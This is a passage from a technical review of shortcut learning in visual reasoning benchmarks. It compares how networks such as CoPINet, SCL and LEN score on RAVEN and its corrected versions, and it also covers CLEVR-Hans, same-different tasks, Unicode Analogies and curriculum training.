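Wu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that this works. Their network, the Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL), scores the choices separately. With the context panels, SCL and CoPINet were almost equal on RAVEN, at 91.6% and 91.4%. Without them, CoPINet reached 95.0% and SCL fell to 12.2%, which is chance. Two networks with the same headline accuracy can therefore differ completely in what they are able to do without the question. (Małkiński and Mańdziuk list 94.2% for a context-blind SCL in their survey, the same figure as for CoPINet.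 This contradicts Wu and colleagues' own result and is probably an error.)

Benny and colleagues compared a ResNet that received all the choices at once with one that scored them separately. On RAVEN, the first scored 72.5% and the second 40.4%. On PGM, where the shortcut is weak, the separate version did better, with 48.9% against 41.1%, so the gap on RAVEN does not mean that separate scoring makes a network worse at reasoning. When Benny and colleagues removed CoPINet's contrast module so that no information could pass between the choices, its score on RAVEN fell from 91.4% to 18.4%.

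It is not always clear which networks process each answer choice independently. Spratley and colleagues count the Logic Embedding Network, which Zheng and colleagues built for their experiments on distractors, among them, but Benny and colleagues found that one of its components took in all sixteen pictures. When they restricted that component to the context panels, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 29.9% on RAVEN but only from 68.1% to 65.6% on PGM. A single component can evidently give a network access to the shortcut, even if the rest of the network handles the choices one by one.

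Scoring each answer choice separately blocks only cues that require comparing choices. If the correct pictures in a dataset tended to be darker than the wrong ones, a network could still learn to give dark pictures higher scores, so designers have to check for such cues.

### What a context-blind score leaves open

A high context-blind score proves that a network can find the answer from the choices alone, but not that a network trained with the context panels found it that way. The context-blind model is usually a separate network that sees only the choices. A network with access to both could use the rule in some puzzles and the shortcut in others, or combine them by using the choices to eliminate some answers and the context to decide between the rest.

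The indirect evidence that CoPINet exploited the shortcut is strong. Its contrast module was indispensable on RAVEN, and its accuracy rose to 95.0% when Wu and colleagues masked the context panels. They say only that this result suggests CoPINet exploited the shortcut, and they do not specify whether they retrained the network after masking. If they masked the panels only during testing, the result would show that the trained network did not need them. If they retrained it, which seems likelier given that accuracy rose, the result shows only what CoPINet can learn from the answer choices alone.

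A more direct test would keep the trained network and its answer sets unchanged but replace the context panels with those of another puzzle. The network's answer would often change if it followed the rule, but not if it followed the majority. Another approach is to remove the cue from the answer sets and retrain the network. When Hu and colleagues did this, CoPINet's accuracy fell to 46.1%.

A low context-blind score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the network may be unable to use the cue. SCL's context-blind score of 12.2% would have wrongly suggested that the original RAVEN's answer sets contained no such cue. A proper test of an answer set requires a network that can compare the choices.

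## The same models on corrected answer sets

Hu et al. and Benny et al. each repaired RAVEN by replacing its wrong choices. The context panels and correct answers stay the same, so every puzzle keeps its rules. Any change in a network's accuracy must therefore come from the new wrong choices or from a difference in training.

### Two ways to rebuild the wrong choices

Hu and colleagues named their version I-RAVEN, for "Impartial RAVEN", and their method the attribute bisection tree. The method starts with only the correct answer and runs for three rounds. In each round, it picks an attribute and a new value for it, copies every picture in the set, and gives the copies the new value. The set doubles each round, growing from one picture to eight.

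Suppose the correct answer is a large black pentagon. If the program picks shape in the first round, it might add a large black square. If it then picks size, it adds a small pentagon and a small square, both black. In the third round, it adds grey copies of all four. The eight choices cover every combination of two shapes, two sizes and two colours, and each value appears in exactly four of them.

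No value is in the majority, so the trick that solved the original RAVEN no longer works. Counting near neighbours does not help either, because every choice in I-RAVEN differs from exactly three others in a single attribute, whereas the correct answer in the original sets differed from all seven others in this way. The program could have produced the same eight pictures by starting from the small grey square, so a solver cannot tell from their arrangement which picture it started from.

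A cue could still survive if some values were correct more often than others, for example if correct answers tended to be darker than wrong ones. Małkiński and Mańdziuk report context-blind scores on I-RAVEN of 12.2% for a ResNet and 14.2% for CoPINet, and treat both as equivalent to guessing. On 14,000 test puzzles, the standard error for guessing is about 0.28 percentage points, so CoPINet's score is six standard errors above chance. I-RAVEN may therefore contain a slight cue, but it would add less than two percentage points to accuracy.

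Benny and colleagues built their version, RAVEN-FAIR, by adding one wrong choice at a time. At each step, the program picks any picture already in the set and changes one of its attributes, so a wrong choice can be a variation on another wrong choice. A context-blind ResNet scored 17.2% on RAVEN-FAIR and 12.5% on I-RAVEN, which is why Małkiński and Mańdziuk recommend I-RAVEN.

The remaining cue in RAVEN-FAIR may arise because the correct answer is there from the start, so the program can copy it at all seven steps. If the program picks among the existing pictures with equal probability, the correct answer averages 2.6 direct links to other choices, compared with 1.75 across all eight choices. But the first wrong choice also averages 2.6, so choosing the picture with the most links would often give the wrong answer.

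### Scores before and after the repair

The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, that Małkiński and Mańdziuk collected. LEN is the Logic Embedding Network of Zheng and colleagues. CNN-LSTM is a simple network that reads the panels one after another, and NCD is a network that trains without labels showing which choices are correct.

| Network | RAVEN | I-RAVEN | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPINet | 91.4 | 46.1 | −45.3 |
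| LEN | 72.9 | 41.4 | −31.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 53.4 | 40.3 | −13.1 |
| SCL | 91.6 | 95.0 | +3.4 |
| CNN-LSTM | 13.1 | 18.9 | +5.8 |
| WReN | 14.7 | 23.8 | +9.1 |
| NCD | 37.0 | 48.2 | +11.2 |

CoPINet and SCL were 0.2 points apart on the original dataset but 48.9 points apart on the corrected one. NCD was 54 points behind CoPINet on the original dataset but scored higher than it on the corrected one. *Learning to Reason over Visual Objects* (Mondal, Webb and Cohen, 2023) gives slightly different I-RAVEN scores for some networks, such as 39.0% for LEN and 46.3% for CoPINet, but the pattern is the same.

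CoPINet's 46.1% shows what the design can learn when the answer set offers no shortcut, not how many of the original puzzles it had solved by applying the rules. The result also depends on the training method. Małkiński and Mańdziuk raised it to 57.1% with their own method, which teaches a network to give similar representations to puzzles that follow the same rules.

The fall for ResNet-18 probably understates the shortcut's effect. The dataset's creators reported 53.4% on RAVEN, but another group reached 77.2% with a ResNet-18. Spratley and colleagues found that a ResNet begins to overfit early on RAVEN unless researchers add dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. The creators' network may have been too poorly trained to make full use of the shortcut.

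Some odd results on individual layouts disappeared once the shortcut was gone. CoPINet had done slightly better on 3×3 grids than on 2×2 grids, but on I-RAVEN it scored 31.9% on the larger grid and 36.8% on the smaller. It had also done better with two objects than with one, but now scored 54.4% with one object and about 52% on the three layouts with two. ResNet-18 still did better with two objects side by side (51.2%) than with one (44.7%), so the shortcut cannot have been the only cause.

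Małkiński and Mańdziuk's table lists no results on corrected answer sets for many of the published scores. DCNet, for example, reached 93.6% on RAVEN with a module similar to the one CoPINet uses to compare choices, so its score is open to the same doubt. Spratley and colleagues' Rel-AIR reached 94.1% while scoring each choice separately, so its result is more credible.

### Why some scores rose

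SCL and WReN scored higher on I-RAVEN, whereas a general increase in difficulty would have lowered their scores too. Their gains suggest that the new answer sets are easier for a network that judges each choice against the context. Without those gains, the other models' lower scores would be little evidence of shortcuts, because I-RAVEN might simply have been a harder dataset.

A short calculation shows why. In the earlier pentagon example, two of the original wrong choices differed from the correct answer in shape, two in size and three in colour. Suppose a solver works out some of the correct attributes from the context, rules out every choice that conflicts with them, and guesses among the rest. The table gives the solver's expected accuracy in per cent.

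| What the solver has worked out | Original RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Shape | 16.7 | 25 |
| Shape and size | 25 | 50 |
| Shape, size and colour | 100 | 100 |

Each attribute that a network identifies correctly halves the remaining choices in I-RAVEN. In the original, knowing the shape removes only two choices, because the other five wrong choices also have the correct shape. Partial knowledge of the rules therefore helps more on I-RAVEN. A network can score close to 50% there without fully solving any puzzle, so the scores of 40% to 48% in the comparison of networks may reflect many half-solved puzzles.

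The original answer sets also penalise a network that has learned nothing useful. Suppose it gives each shape, size and colour an arbitrary number of points and picks the choice with the highest total. In the pentagon example, it picks the correct answer only if that answer's shape gets more points than two others, its size more than two others and its colour more than three others. The probability of this is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/4, or 2.8%, far below the 12.5% from guessing. In I-RAVEN, each correct value has only one alternative, so the probability is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, the same as guessing.

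Real networks are less simple, but some of their results fit this account. On the original RAVEN, WReN scored 7.5% with two objects side by side and 6.3% with one above the other. On I-RAVEN it scored at least 21% on every layout. Spratley and colleagues took a ResNet that scores each choice separately, trained it on one of these two layouts and tested it on the other. Its accuracy was 3.7% in one direction and 3.0% in the other. They attribute this to the objects in the two layouts hardly overlapping, which left the network with little it could transfer. That would explain accuracy no better than chance, but the structure of the answer sets could explain why it was worse.

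The calculation also affects comparisons with people. SCL's 95.0% on I-RAVEN is not clear evidence of superhuman performance, because the human score of 84.4% comes from RAVEN's original answer sets. On I-RAVEN, people who worked out only some of the attributes would probably have scored higher, while any who had noticed the majority trick would no longer have benefited from it.

### Describing the missing picture before seeing the choices

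Scoring each choice separately prevents a network from comparing the choices. Another defence is to have the network predict the answer before it receives them. Kwiatkowski and Krawiec (2024), in *Learning Abstract Visual Reasoning via Task Decomposition*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to describe the missing picture as a list of properties. The list gives the layout, the colour, size and shape of each object, and which of 25 possible places contain an object, but omits the angle, which no rule governs.

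For training, they complete each puzzle with the correct answer, hide one of the nine pictures at random, and have the network describe all nine. In a shorter second phase, they hide only the bottom-right picture. The wrong choices never appear in training.

To solve a test puzzle, the network predicts a description of the missing picture from the context panels. The program then puts each choice in the empty cell, and the network generates a description of that choice. A fixed formula selects the choice whose description is closest to the predicted one. Because the formula isn't trained, it can't learn to favour the majority.

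Kwiatkowski and Krawiec's best model scored 97.0% on RAVEN and 95.4% on I-RAVEN. These scores are not directly comparable with SCL's, because the model learned from the generator's full description of every picture, while SCL learned only from the correct choices. They also list a score of 86.8% for MRNet, a network by Benny and colleagues, among earlier I-RAVEN results, but that score comes from RAVEN-FAIR.

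The same model described the missing picture without any error in only 75.6% of RAVEN puzzles. An imperfect description is often enough to identify the right choice. Some of the errors may be unavoidable, because a rule about the number of objects in a grid does not determine their positions, which are random.

Kwiatkowski and Krawiec tested nine versions of their network on both datasets without retraining. The versions differ in whether the network first processes the puzzle panel by panel, row by row or as a whole, and in which picture was hidden during training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

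| Processes the puzzle by | Picture hidden in training | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | Last only | 17.8 | 45.4 |
| Panel | Random | 41.4 | 53.6 |
| Panel | Random, then last | 46.9 | 60.2 |
| Row | Last only | 31.0 | 51.4 |
| Row | Random | 79.2 | 86.4 |
| Row | Random, then last | 82.8 | 88.5 |
| Whole puzzle | Last only | 5.4 | 12.3 |
| Whole puzzle | Random | 96.3 | 94.9 |
| Whole puzzle | Random, then last | 97.0 | 95.4 |

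This is the cleanest evidence that I-RAVEN's wrong choices are easier for a solver that does not compare them. Each row is one trained network that makes the same predictions for the missing pictures on both datasets, so only the wrong choices can have changed its score. Seven of the nine networks scored higher on I-RAVEN. Those with mediocre predictions gained the most, as expected if partial knowledge helps more on I-RAVEN.

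The weakest version scored 5.4% on RAVEN and 12.3% on I-RAVEN, which closely matches the calculation for a solver with arbitrary preferences. Kwiatkowski and Krawiec suggest that it scored so low because the bottom-right picture was always hidden during its training, so it never learned to describe one. The two best versions scored about 1.5 points lower on I-RAVEN than on RAVEN. They had little to gain from easier elimination, but it is unclear why their scores fell.

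### Drawing the missing picture

Pekar, Benny and Wolf (2020), in *Generating Correct Answers for Progressive Matrices Intelligence Tests*, went further and trained a network to draw the answer. Its generator receives only the context panels as input, so it cannot look for a majority among the answer choices. The choices still influence its training, which rewards drawings that relate to the rest of their row and column as the correct answer does and penalises those that relate to them as the wrong choices do.

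A drawing is harder to grade than a multiple-choice answer because it can be correct without matching the picture in the dataset. Pekar and colleagues therefore replaced the correct choice with the drawing and measured how often another network, MRNet, picked it over the seven wrong choices. On RAVEN-FAIR, MRNet picked the drawing 60.7% of the time. When they passed the true answer through their image generator, which degrades it slightly, MRNet picked it 69.5% of the time. It picked random generated images only 8.9% of the time, so it was not simply picking whichever picture looked different from the rest.

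These percentages depend on MRNet's mistakes, so Pekar and colleagues also asked 22 people to compare drawings for PGM with the correct answers on the attribute that the rule governed. They judged 70.1% of the drawings correct, compared with 6.4% of randomly selected choices.

Drawing the answer avoids the shortcut, but random attributes make the dataset's picture unpredictable, as they did for RAISE. To handle this, Pekar and colleagues added randomness to only part of the network's internal description of the picture, aiming to vary only the irrelevant attributes. MRNet picked 65.4% of the resulting drawings on PGM. The share fell to 60.1% when they trained without this randomness and to 53.3% when they applied the standard method to the whole description.

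### The dispute over LEN

Spratley and colleagues argued that WReN's and LEN's published results on the original RAVEN were still valid because both networks process the answer choices independently. They therefore treated the 78.3% that LEN reached with a specially chosen training order as the score to beat. But LEN without that training order scored 31.5 points lower on I-RAVEN than on RAVEN, while WReN's score rose.

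Published descriptions of LEN differ on whether it scores each choice separately. Zheng and colleagues give a formula in which the score of a choice depends on that choice, the eight context panels and a summary of the whole context. Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe the summary in the same way. If this description is correct, Spratley and colleagues are right. Pekar and colleagues, however, group LEN with CoPINet as a network that considers all the answers at once.

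The best explanation is that the network Zheng and colleagues tested did not match their formula. Benny and colleagues found that the component producing the summary took in all sixteen panels. Restricting it to the context panels cut LEN's accuracy on RAVEN to 29.9% but had little effect on PGM.

LEN's results by layout also suggest that it used the shortcut. On RAVEN, it did better on 3×3 grids (62.1%) than on 2×2 grids (57.5%), and better on an object inside a larger one (84.4%) than on a single object (80.2%). On I-RAVEN, both differences reversed. Between the two datasets, accuracy fell least on the single object, by 23.8 points, and most on the 2×2 grid inside a larger object, by 39.8 points. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the majority was weakest with a single object.

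Other explanations are possible but less convincing. LEN's training compares the scores of all eight choices, so what it learns about each one depends partly on the others, but WReN and SCL train in the same way and their scores rose. A change in difficulty is also an unlikely explanation, since the new wrong choices seem to be easier for networks that score choices separately.

Differences in training could account for part of LEN's fall. Zheng and colleagues produced its RAVEN score, while Hu and colleagues produced its I-RAVEN score. The two published scores for ResNet-18 on RAVEN differ by almost 24 points, even though the design is the same. But differences in training would not explain why restricting one component hurt performance so much more on RAVEN than on PGM.

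It is also unclear whether Hu and colleagues ran LEN's original code or implemented its formula. If they ran the original code, the 41.4% would be the score of a network that could still compare the choices, though doing so would barely have helped. If they followed the formula, the 41.4% should be compared with the restricted version's 29.9% on RAVEN, and LEN would have gained 11.5 points, about as much as WReN and NCD did. Training both versions on both datasets with the same settings would separate the effect of the component from that of the training.

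## Tests in which an irrelevant cue predicts the answer

RAVEN's shortcut was in the makeup of its answer sets, and researchers removed it by replacing the wrong choices. A shortcut can also be a visible attribute, such as a colour that goes with the right answer throughout the training data. Researchers deliberately include such a cue in some datasets. They train a network on pictures in which the cue and the rule indicate the same answer, then test it on pictures in which the cue no longer matches the right answer.

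A simple example is ColorMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which each digit from zero to nine has its own colour during training. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) trained a small convolutional neural network (CNN) on it. The network classified 100% of the training digits correctly, but only 23% of test digits whose colours no longer matched. For example, it classified a zero as a nine when the zero had the colour of the training nines.

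### Why training does not favour the rule

A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far its answers are from the correct labels. For *N* training pictures, the usual loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

where *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label *y*ᵢ of picture *x*ᵢ. Suppose every zero in the training data is red, and nothing else is. A network that recognises the shape of a zero and a network that recognises red can give the same probabilities for every picture, so they have the same loss. Validation pictures with the same colours can't separate them either. Only pictures in which colour and shape disagree can do that.

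A network therefore learns whichever of the two is easier for it. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this to the network's architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method. Their star-and-moon network learned the objects' positions because it was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel. They note that a CNN would have prevented this shortcut, because it applies the same filters across the whole picture. The usual optimisation methods also tend towards simple functions.

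The loss function contributes to shortcut learning because the training signal weakens once a network has found a simple predictor that works. With two classes, an untrained network gives the correct label a probability *p* of about 0.5. The training signal at its output is proportional to 1 − *p*. If the network learns the cue first and *p* rises to 0.99, 1 − *p* falls from about 0.5 to 0.01, which leaves about a fiftieth of the original signal for learning the rule.

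More data helps only if it includes pictures in which the cue fails. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) argues that enlarging a collection of photographs with similar backgrounds does little to prevent shortcut learning if the new photographs have the same bias.

Hermann and colleagues treat a cue's predictivity and its availability as separate influences, but predictivity may affect availability. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports an experiment in which a cue became more available, as measured in the trained network, when it agreed with the label more often. However, this measure can miss a cue that the network learns later than another one.

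### The design of CLEVR-Hans

Stammer and colleagues built the CLEVR-Hans dataset to test for shortcuts in more complex pictures. Its images are computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders that vary in size, colour, material and position. The dataset is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' body language.

The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes, each with 3,000 training scenes, 750 validation scenes and 750 test scenes.

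| Class | Objects that define it | Training and validation scenes | Test scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large cube and large cylinder | The cube is always grey | The cube has a random colour |
| 2 | Small sphere and small metal cube | The sphere is always metal | The sphere is metal or rubber |
| 3 | Large blue sphere and small yellow sphere | No added cue | No change |

A rule that requires the cube in class 1 to be grey fits the training scenes at least as well as the intended rule. A network can't avoid this problem by ignoring colour, because class 3 depends on it. CLEVR-Hans7 adds four classes, two of which have cues, and some of its rules involve counting or the positions of objects.

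The plain network is a shortened ResNet. The concept-based network has two stages. The first, pretrained on ordinary CLEVR scenes, turns the picture into a list of objects with their shape, size, colour, material and position. The second classifies this list. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over five training runs, and its last column is for training with corrected explanations.

| Dataset | Network | Validation, with cue | Test, without cue | Test, after correction |
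|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | Plain | 99.6 | 70.3 | 70.8 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | Concept-based | 98.6 | 81.7 | 91.3 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | Plain | 96.1 | 84.5 | 89.3 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | Concept-based | 96.9 | 91.0 | 95.0 |

On CLEVR-Hans3, accuracy fell by 29 points for the plain network and 17 points for the concept-based one. Splitting a scene into named attributes made the drop smaller but didn't eliminate it. Once "grey" is a separate attribute, the second stage can use it as easily as "cube".

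The plain network had much more trouble with the grey cube than with the metal sphere, although each cue appeared in every training scene of its class. This fits the idea of availability, because the colour of a large cube fills many pixels, whereas the material of a small sphere mainly changes its shine.

All the networks did better on the three original classes when trained on those classes as part of CLEVR-Hans7. Stammer and colleagues suggest this is because a large grey cube can also appear in scenes of other classes if there is no large cylinder. More classes mean more such scenes, so grey becomes a less reliable sign of class 1.

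### How the cue differs from those in matrix puzzles

In CLEVR-Hans, the shortcut is an irrelevant attribute, the cube's colour, which predicts the answer in training. The colour is random in the test, so it becomes a distractor there. By contrast, PGM's random attributes can't be used in place of the rule, and RAVEN's shortcut did not depend on any particular colour or shape.

The methods that exposed or blocked RAVEN's shortcut are of little use here. Scoring each picture separately doesn't help, because the grey cube is visible in a single picture. A context-blind model has no equivalent either, because the cue and the evidence for the rule are in the same object. The experimenter can't hide one without hiding the other, so the test has to change the cue instead.

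The network may score lower on the test because it relied on grey, or because it learned the rule but struggled with a variety of colours it had not seen in that class. A network trained on scenes with random colours would be a useful control, since it would show how hard the test is when training does not include the misleading cue.

### Correcting the network's explanations

Stammer and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by changing what the network based its decisions on. For the concept-based network, they used a method that estimates how much each attribute of each object contributed to the decision. It raises the values in the object list gradually from zero to their actual level and adds up the effect of each on the output. They then added a penalty to the loss:

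total loss = classification loss + *λ* Σ (*A*_d − *e*_d)²

Here *e*_d is the estimated importance of attribute *d*, *A*_d is 1 if the attribute belongs to the class rule and 0 otherwise, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. In class 1, the penalty pushes the network to rely on the size and shape of the cube and cylinder, not on grey.

The corrections raised the network's test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 from 81.7% to 91.3%. When Stammer and colleagues replaced the first stage's object list with a perfect one, the corrected network was almost always right, so most of the remaining errors came from misrecognised objects. But the corrections were simulated directly from the true class rules. The result shows that a network can learn to ignore a cue when someone supplies the rule, which is much more information than a class label.

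The plain network has no list of attributes, so its corrections could only mark the relevant objects in the picture. They raised its accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 by just 0.4 points. A heat map that highlights the large cube is already in the right place, and it can't show whether the network is using the cube's shape or its colour. On the seven-class version, visual corrections added 4.8 points, slightly more than the 4.0 points the concept-based network gained from its own corrections, so Stammer and colleagues' conclusion that visual corrections fail on CLEVR-Hans is too strong for that version.

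Stammer and colleagues also tried a single instruction that would be easier for a person to give, which was that the colour grey should never matter. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the overall figure is the average of the three classes, accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. They call the overall effect a minor advantage and do not discuss this loss. The results varied widely between runs, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but blocking one cue clearly changed other parts of the network's behaviour.

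### Judging whether two shapes match

In a same–different task, a network has to decide whether two shapes in a picture are identical. Matthew Ricci, who worked on several of these experiments, told Quanta Magazine (2021) that the question has "nothing to do with" an image's features. Two blue triangles match, and so do two red circles. A network that has learned the relation should be able to apply it to any shapes.

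In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) tested CNNs on pictures containing small square patterns of black and white pixels. They used the same pictures for two tasks. In the same–different task, the network judged whether the patterns were identical, and in the spatial task, whether they lay side by side or one above the other. The networks learned the spatial task almost at once, whatever the size of the picture. On the same–different task, more than half of the training runs never got above chance when the picture was wider than 60 pixels, even with 20 million training examples.

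The size of the patterns made no clear difference, even though there are 512 possible patterns of 3×3 pixels and about 560 trillion of 7×7. The networks therefore can't have been memorising individual patterns. Kim and colleagues suggest that the networks learned templates that subtract one region of the picture from another, with a separate template for each relative position of the two patterns. Widening the picture from 60 to 180 pixels gives about ten times as many relative positions. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, call this rote memorisation, though the networks would be memorising arrangements rather than shapes.

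Position is a distracting attribute in this task, so the experiment shows how irrelevant variation can hinder learning. Another experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closer to testing for a shortcut. They trained a relation network, which compares parts of a picture in pairs much as WReN compares panels, on objects with two possible shapes and six colours, leaving one combination out of the training data. Accuracy rose to about 90% with the other 11 combinations but stayed at chance on pictures with the missing one. For example, a network trained on cyan circles and green squares could still fail to match two cyan squares. With only 11 kinds of object, it could do well in training by learning which pairs count as "same".

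Larger networks can learn the same–different task. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke and colleagues object that others had cited Kim and colleagues' results as proof that CNNs cannot learn same–different relations, although the CNNs in that study had only a few layers. *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* cites later work in which ResNets exceeded 99% on one same–different task while the shallower AlexNet stayed at chance. But the test shapes in this task come from the same generator as the training shapes, so a high score doesn't show that the network would recognise a match in another style.

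### The same relation in another drawing style

Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, trained networks on pairs of irregular outlines and tested them on nine other styles. They measured the probability that a network gives a matching pair a higher score than a non-matching one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The table shows the range for each style.

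| Style of the test shapes | ResNet-50 | Relation network |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular polygons, regular polygons, open outlines | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Thicker lines; scrambled shapes | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.8 or more |
| Filled with black | 0.7 or less | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Random line colour; bent lines; arrows | 0.7 or less | 0.7 or less |

Both networks scored above 0.9 on new outlines in the original style but did poorly when the lines were drawn in colour, even though colour does not affect which shapes match. They had evidently learned a comparison that depended on how the training shapes looked.

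A more varied training set helped, but not with every style. Puebla and Bowers trained networks on all ten styles and tested them on four new ones. Scores were between 0.7 and 0.8 for rectangles and lower for the other three. In the same pictures, the networks were almost perfect at judging which shape was further to the right, so they could locate the shapes well enough.

Most of the networks' errors were false matches, possibly because of how the non-matching pairs differ. In the original training data, each non-matching pair consists of two unrelated random outlines, so a network can succeed by checking whether the shapes look roughly alike. That check fails on two arrows that differ only in the direction of their heads. Too coarse a comparison may therefore explain some of the failures, but it can't explain those on coloured and filled polygons, whose non-matching pairs differ as much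 as those in the training data.

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, obtained much better transfer by starting from networks pretrained on large image collections. Their best network was a vision transformer, which can compare any part of a picture with any other. It had been pretrained with CLIP, a method that matches images to their captions. They trained it further on 6,400 pictures in one of four styles, then tested it on all four. The table gives its median accuracy over five runs, in per cent; chance is 50%.

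| Trained on | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

The network trained on squiggles did well on every style of picture, whereas the one trained on coloured shapes was at chance on squiggles. Non-matching coloured shapes differ in shape, texture and colour, so a network can solve the task by comparing colours alone. Squiggles can only be compared by shape. Tartaglini and colleagues found that vision transformers tend to compare colour or texture rather than shape, and that CLIP pretraining weakens this tendency. Good transfer still required removing the colour and texture cues from the training data.

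Without pretraining, the same designs stayed at chance on squiggles, even when the test squiggles were in the same style as the training ones. Pretraining doesn't guarantee transfer, though. The networks that Puebla and Bowers tested were also pretrained, mostly on labelled photographs. Even for the best network here, one of the five runs transferred much worse than the others.

The results of the two studies are compatible. Tartaglini and colleagues used pairs of separate objects as their non-matching examples, not near-copies such as arrows with reversed heads, so a network could do well on their tests without making the finest comparisons. But their results refute the broader claim that standard networks can't transfer the relation to a very different style. Pretraining may not be the only way to achieve this transfer. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different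 Relation* (2025) argues for meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly.

### Matrix puzzles made of written characters

In *Unicode Analogies* (2023), Spratley, Ehinger and Miller made matrix puzzles that show the same relation with different pictures. They used characters from the world's writing systems as the pictures and labelled more than 2,500 of them with the concepts each could represent, such as a number of dots or an enclosed space. One character can represent several concepts, and only the other pictures in the puzzle show which one matters. Each puzzle has two rows of three pictures, with the last one missing, and four answer choices, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

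In the standard version, no character appears in both the training and the test puzzles. Spratley and colleagues also generated puzzles in which the two sets shared characters, to measure the effect of this separation, although the combinations of rule, concept and value still differed. Both versions used only the "constant" rule. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Shared characters | Separate characters |
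|---|---|---|
| Context-blind ResNet | 25.8 | 29.5 |
| ResNet | 31.3 | 30.9 |
| MRNet | 38.5 | 33.9 |
| SCL | 41.0 | 30.1 |
| Rel-Base | 52.2 | 34.5 |

Rel-Base, a network from their earlier work on RAVEN, lost almost 18 points when the characters were new. SCL, which reached 95.0% on I-RAVEN, scored only slightly higher than the context-blind model. Evidently, much of what these networks had learned was tied to particular characters. This is a shortcut in the sense that knowing which characters tend to go together helps only when the same characters reappear.

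Across all the rules, the best network scored 31.1%, compared with 55.5% for 30 people with graduate degrees. Faults in the puzzles may partly explain the people's modest score, because one person labelled all the characters and Spratley and colleagues cannot guarantee that every puzzle has exactly one valid answer. The networks also had few puzzles to learn from, only 8,000 to 10,000 in each version of the dataset, and they tended to overfit.

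In Spratley and colleagues' study, the context-blind model reached 34.0% on puzzles about global properties, such as a character's overall size or amount of ink. The best network with context scored 39.3% on these puzzles, so most of its apparent success could have come from cues in the answer choices. Spratley and colleagues report that the context-blind model never scored more than five points above chance, which is true of their comparison of the rules but not of these puzzles.

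The largest gap between people and networks should be interpreted with similar caution. It comes from a "challenge" version, on which people scored 71.9% and Rel-Base 31.7%. Spratley and colleagues built this version by comparing human and network accuracy on each type of puzzle and keeping the half of the types on which people outperformed the network by the most. If the human score comes from the same answers they used for this selection, as seems likely, it is probably too high, because puzzle types on which people happened to guess well were more likely to be kept.

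## Choosing the order of training examples

Fixing shortcuts requires changing the dataset, but researchers can try to counter distracting attributes by changing only the order in which a network trains on the puzzles. This is a form of curriculum learning, in which training starts with easy examples and adds harder ones, an idea borrowed from teaching. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) divides a curriculum into a measure of each example's difficulty and a schedule for introducing the harder ones. One simple schedule starts with the easiest 40% of the examples and adds another 5% after each pass through the data.

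The same survey lists several drawbacks of curricula that people design in advance. Examples that are easy for people aren't always easy for networks, and a fixed schedule doesn't adjust to how training is going. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the teacher, to choose the mix of puzzles while the first network, the student, learns to solve them. They call the combination Feature Robust Abstract Reasoning (FRAR), and it produced the "teacher" result in their experiment with four small datasets.

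### One training cycle

Zheng and colleagues sort the training puzzles into categories by rule. One category contains puzzles in which the positions of the shapes follow the AND rule. At each step, the teacher outputs each category's share of the next batch, and a program draws puzzles at random in those proportions.

Suppose there are three categories, and the student solves 70% of the validation puzzles about position, 30% of those about size and 60% of those about line colour. The teacher receives these accuracies, along with the student's loss in each category, the average probabilities in its answers, the teacher's own previous output and the number of steps so far. It also receives the losses and accuracies from a longer stretch of training, which indicate whether the student is still improving. (The code that Zheng and colleagues released lists these long-term measurements as still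 to do.)

If the teacher outputs shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, a batch of 100 puzzles will contain about 20 on position, 50 on size and 30 on line colour. The student trains on this batch as usual and then attempts validation puzzles. Its accuracy on them becomes the teacher's reward, and the next cycle begins with the updated losses and accuracies.

The teacher can't train by ordinary gradient descent, because there is no usable derivative of the student's validation accuracy with respect to the shares. Zheng and colleagues use a reinforcement-learning method called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which suits actions that can take any value in a range. As *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) outlines it, DDPG has two networks. The actor turns the current state *s* into an action π(*s*), which here is the set of shares. The critic estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect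 after taking action *a* in state *s*. Training moves the critic's estimate towards

*y* = *r* + *γQ*(*s*′, π(*s*′))

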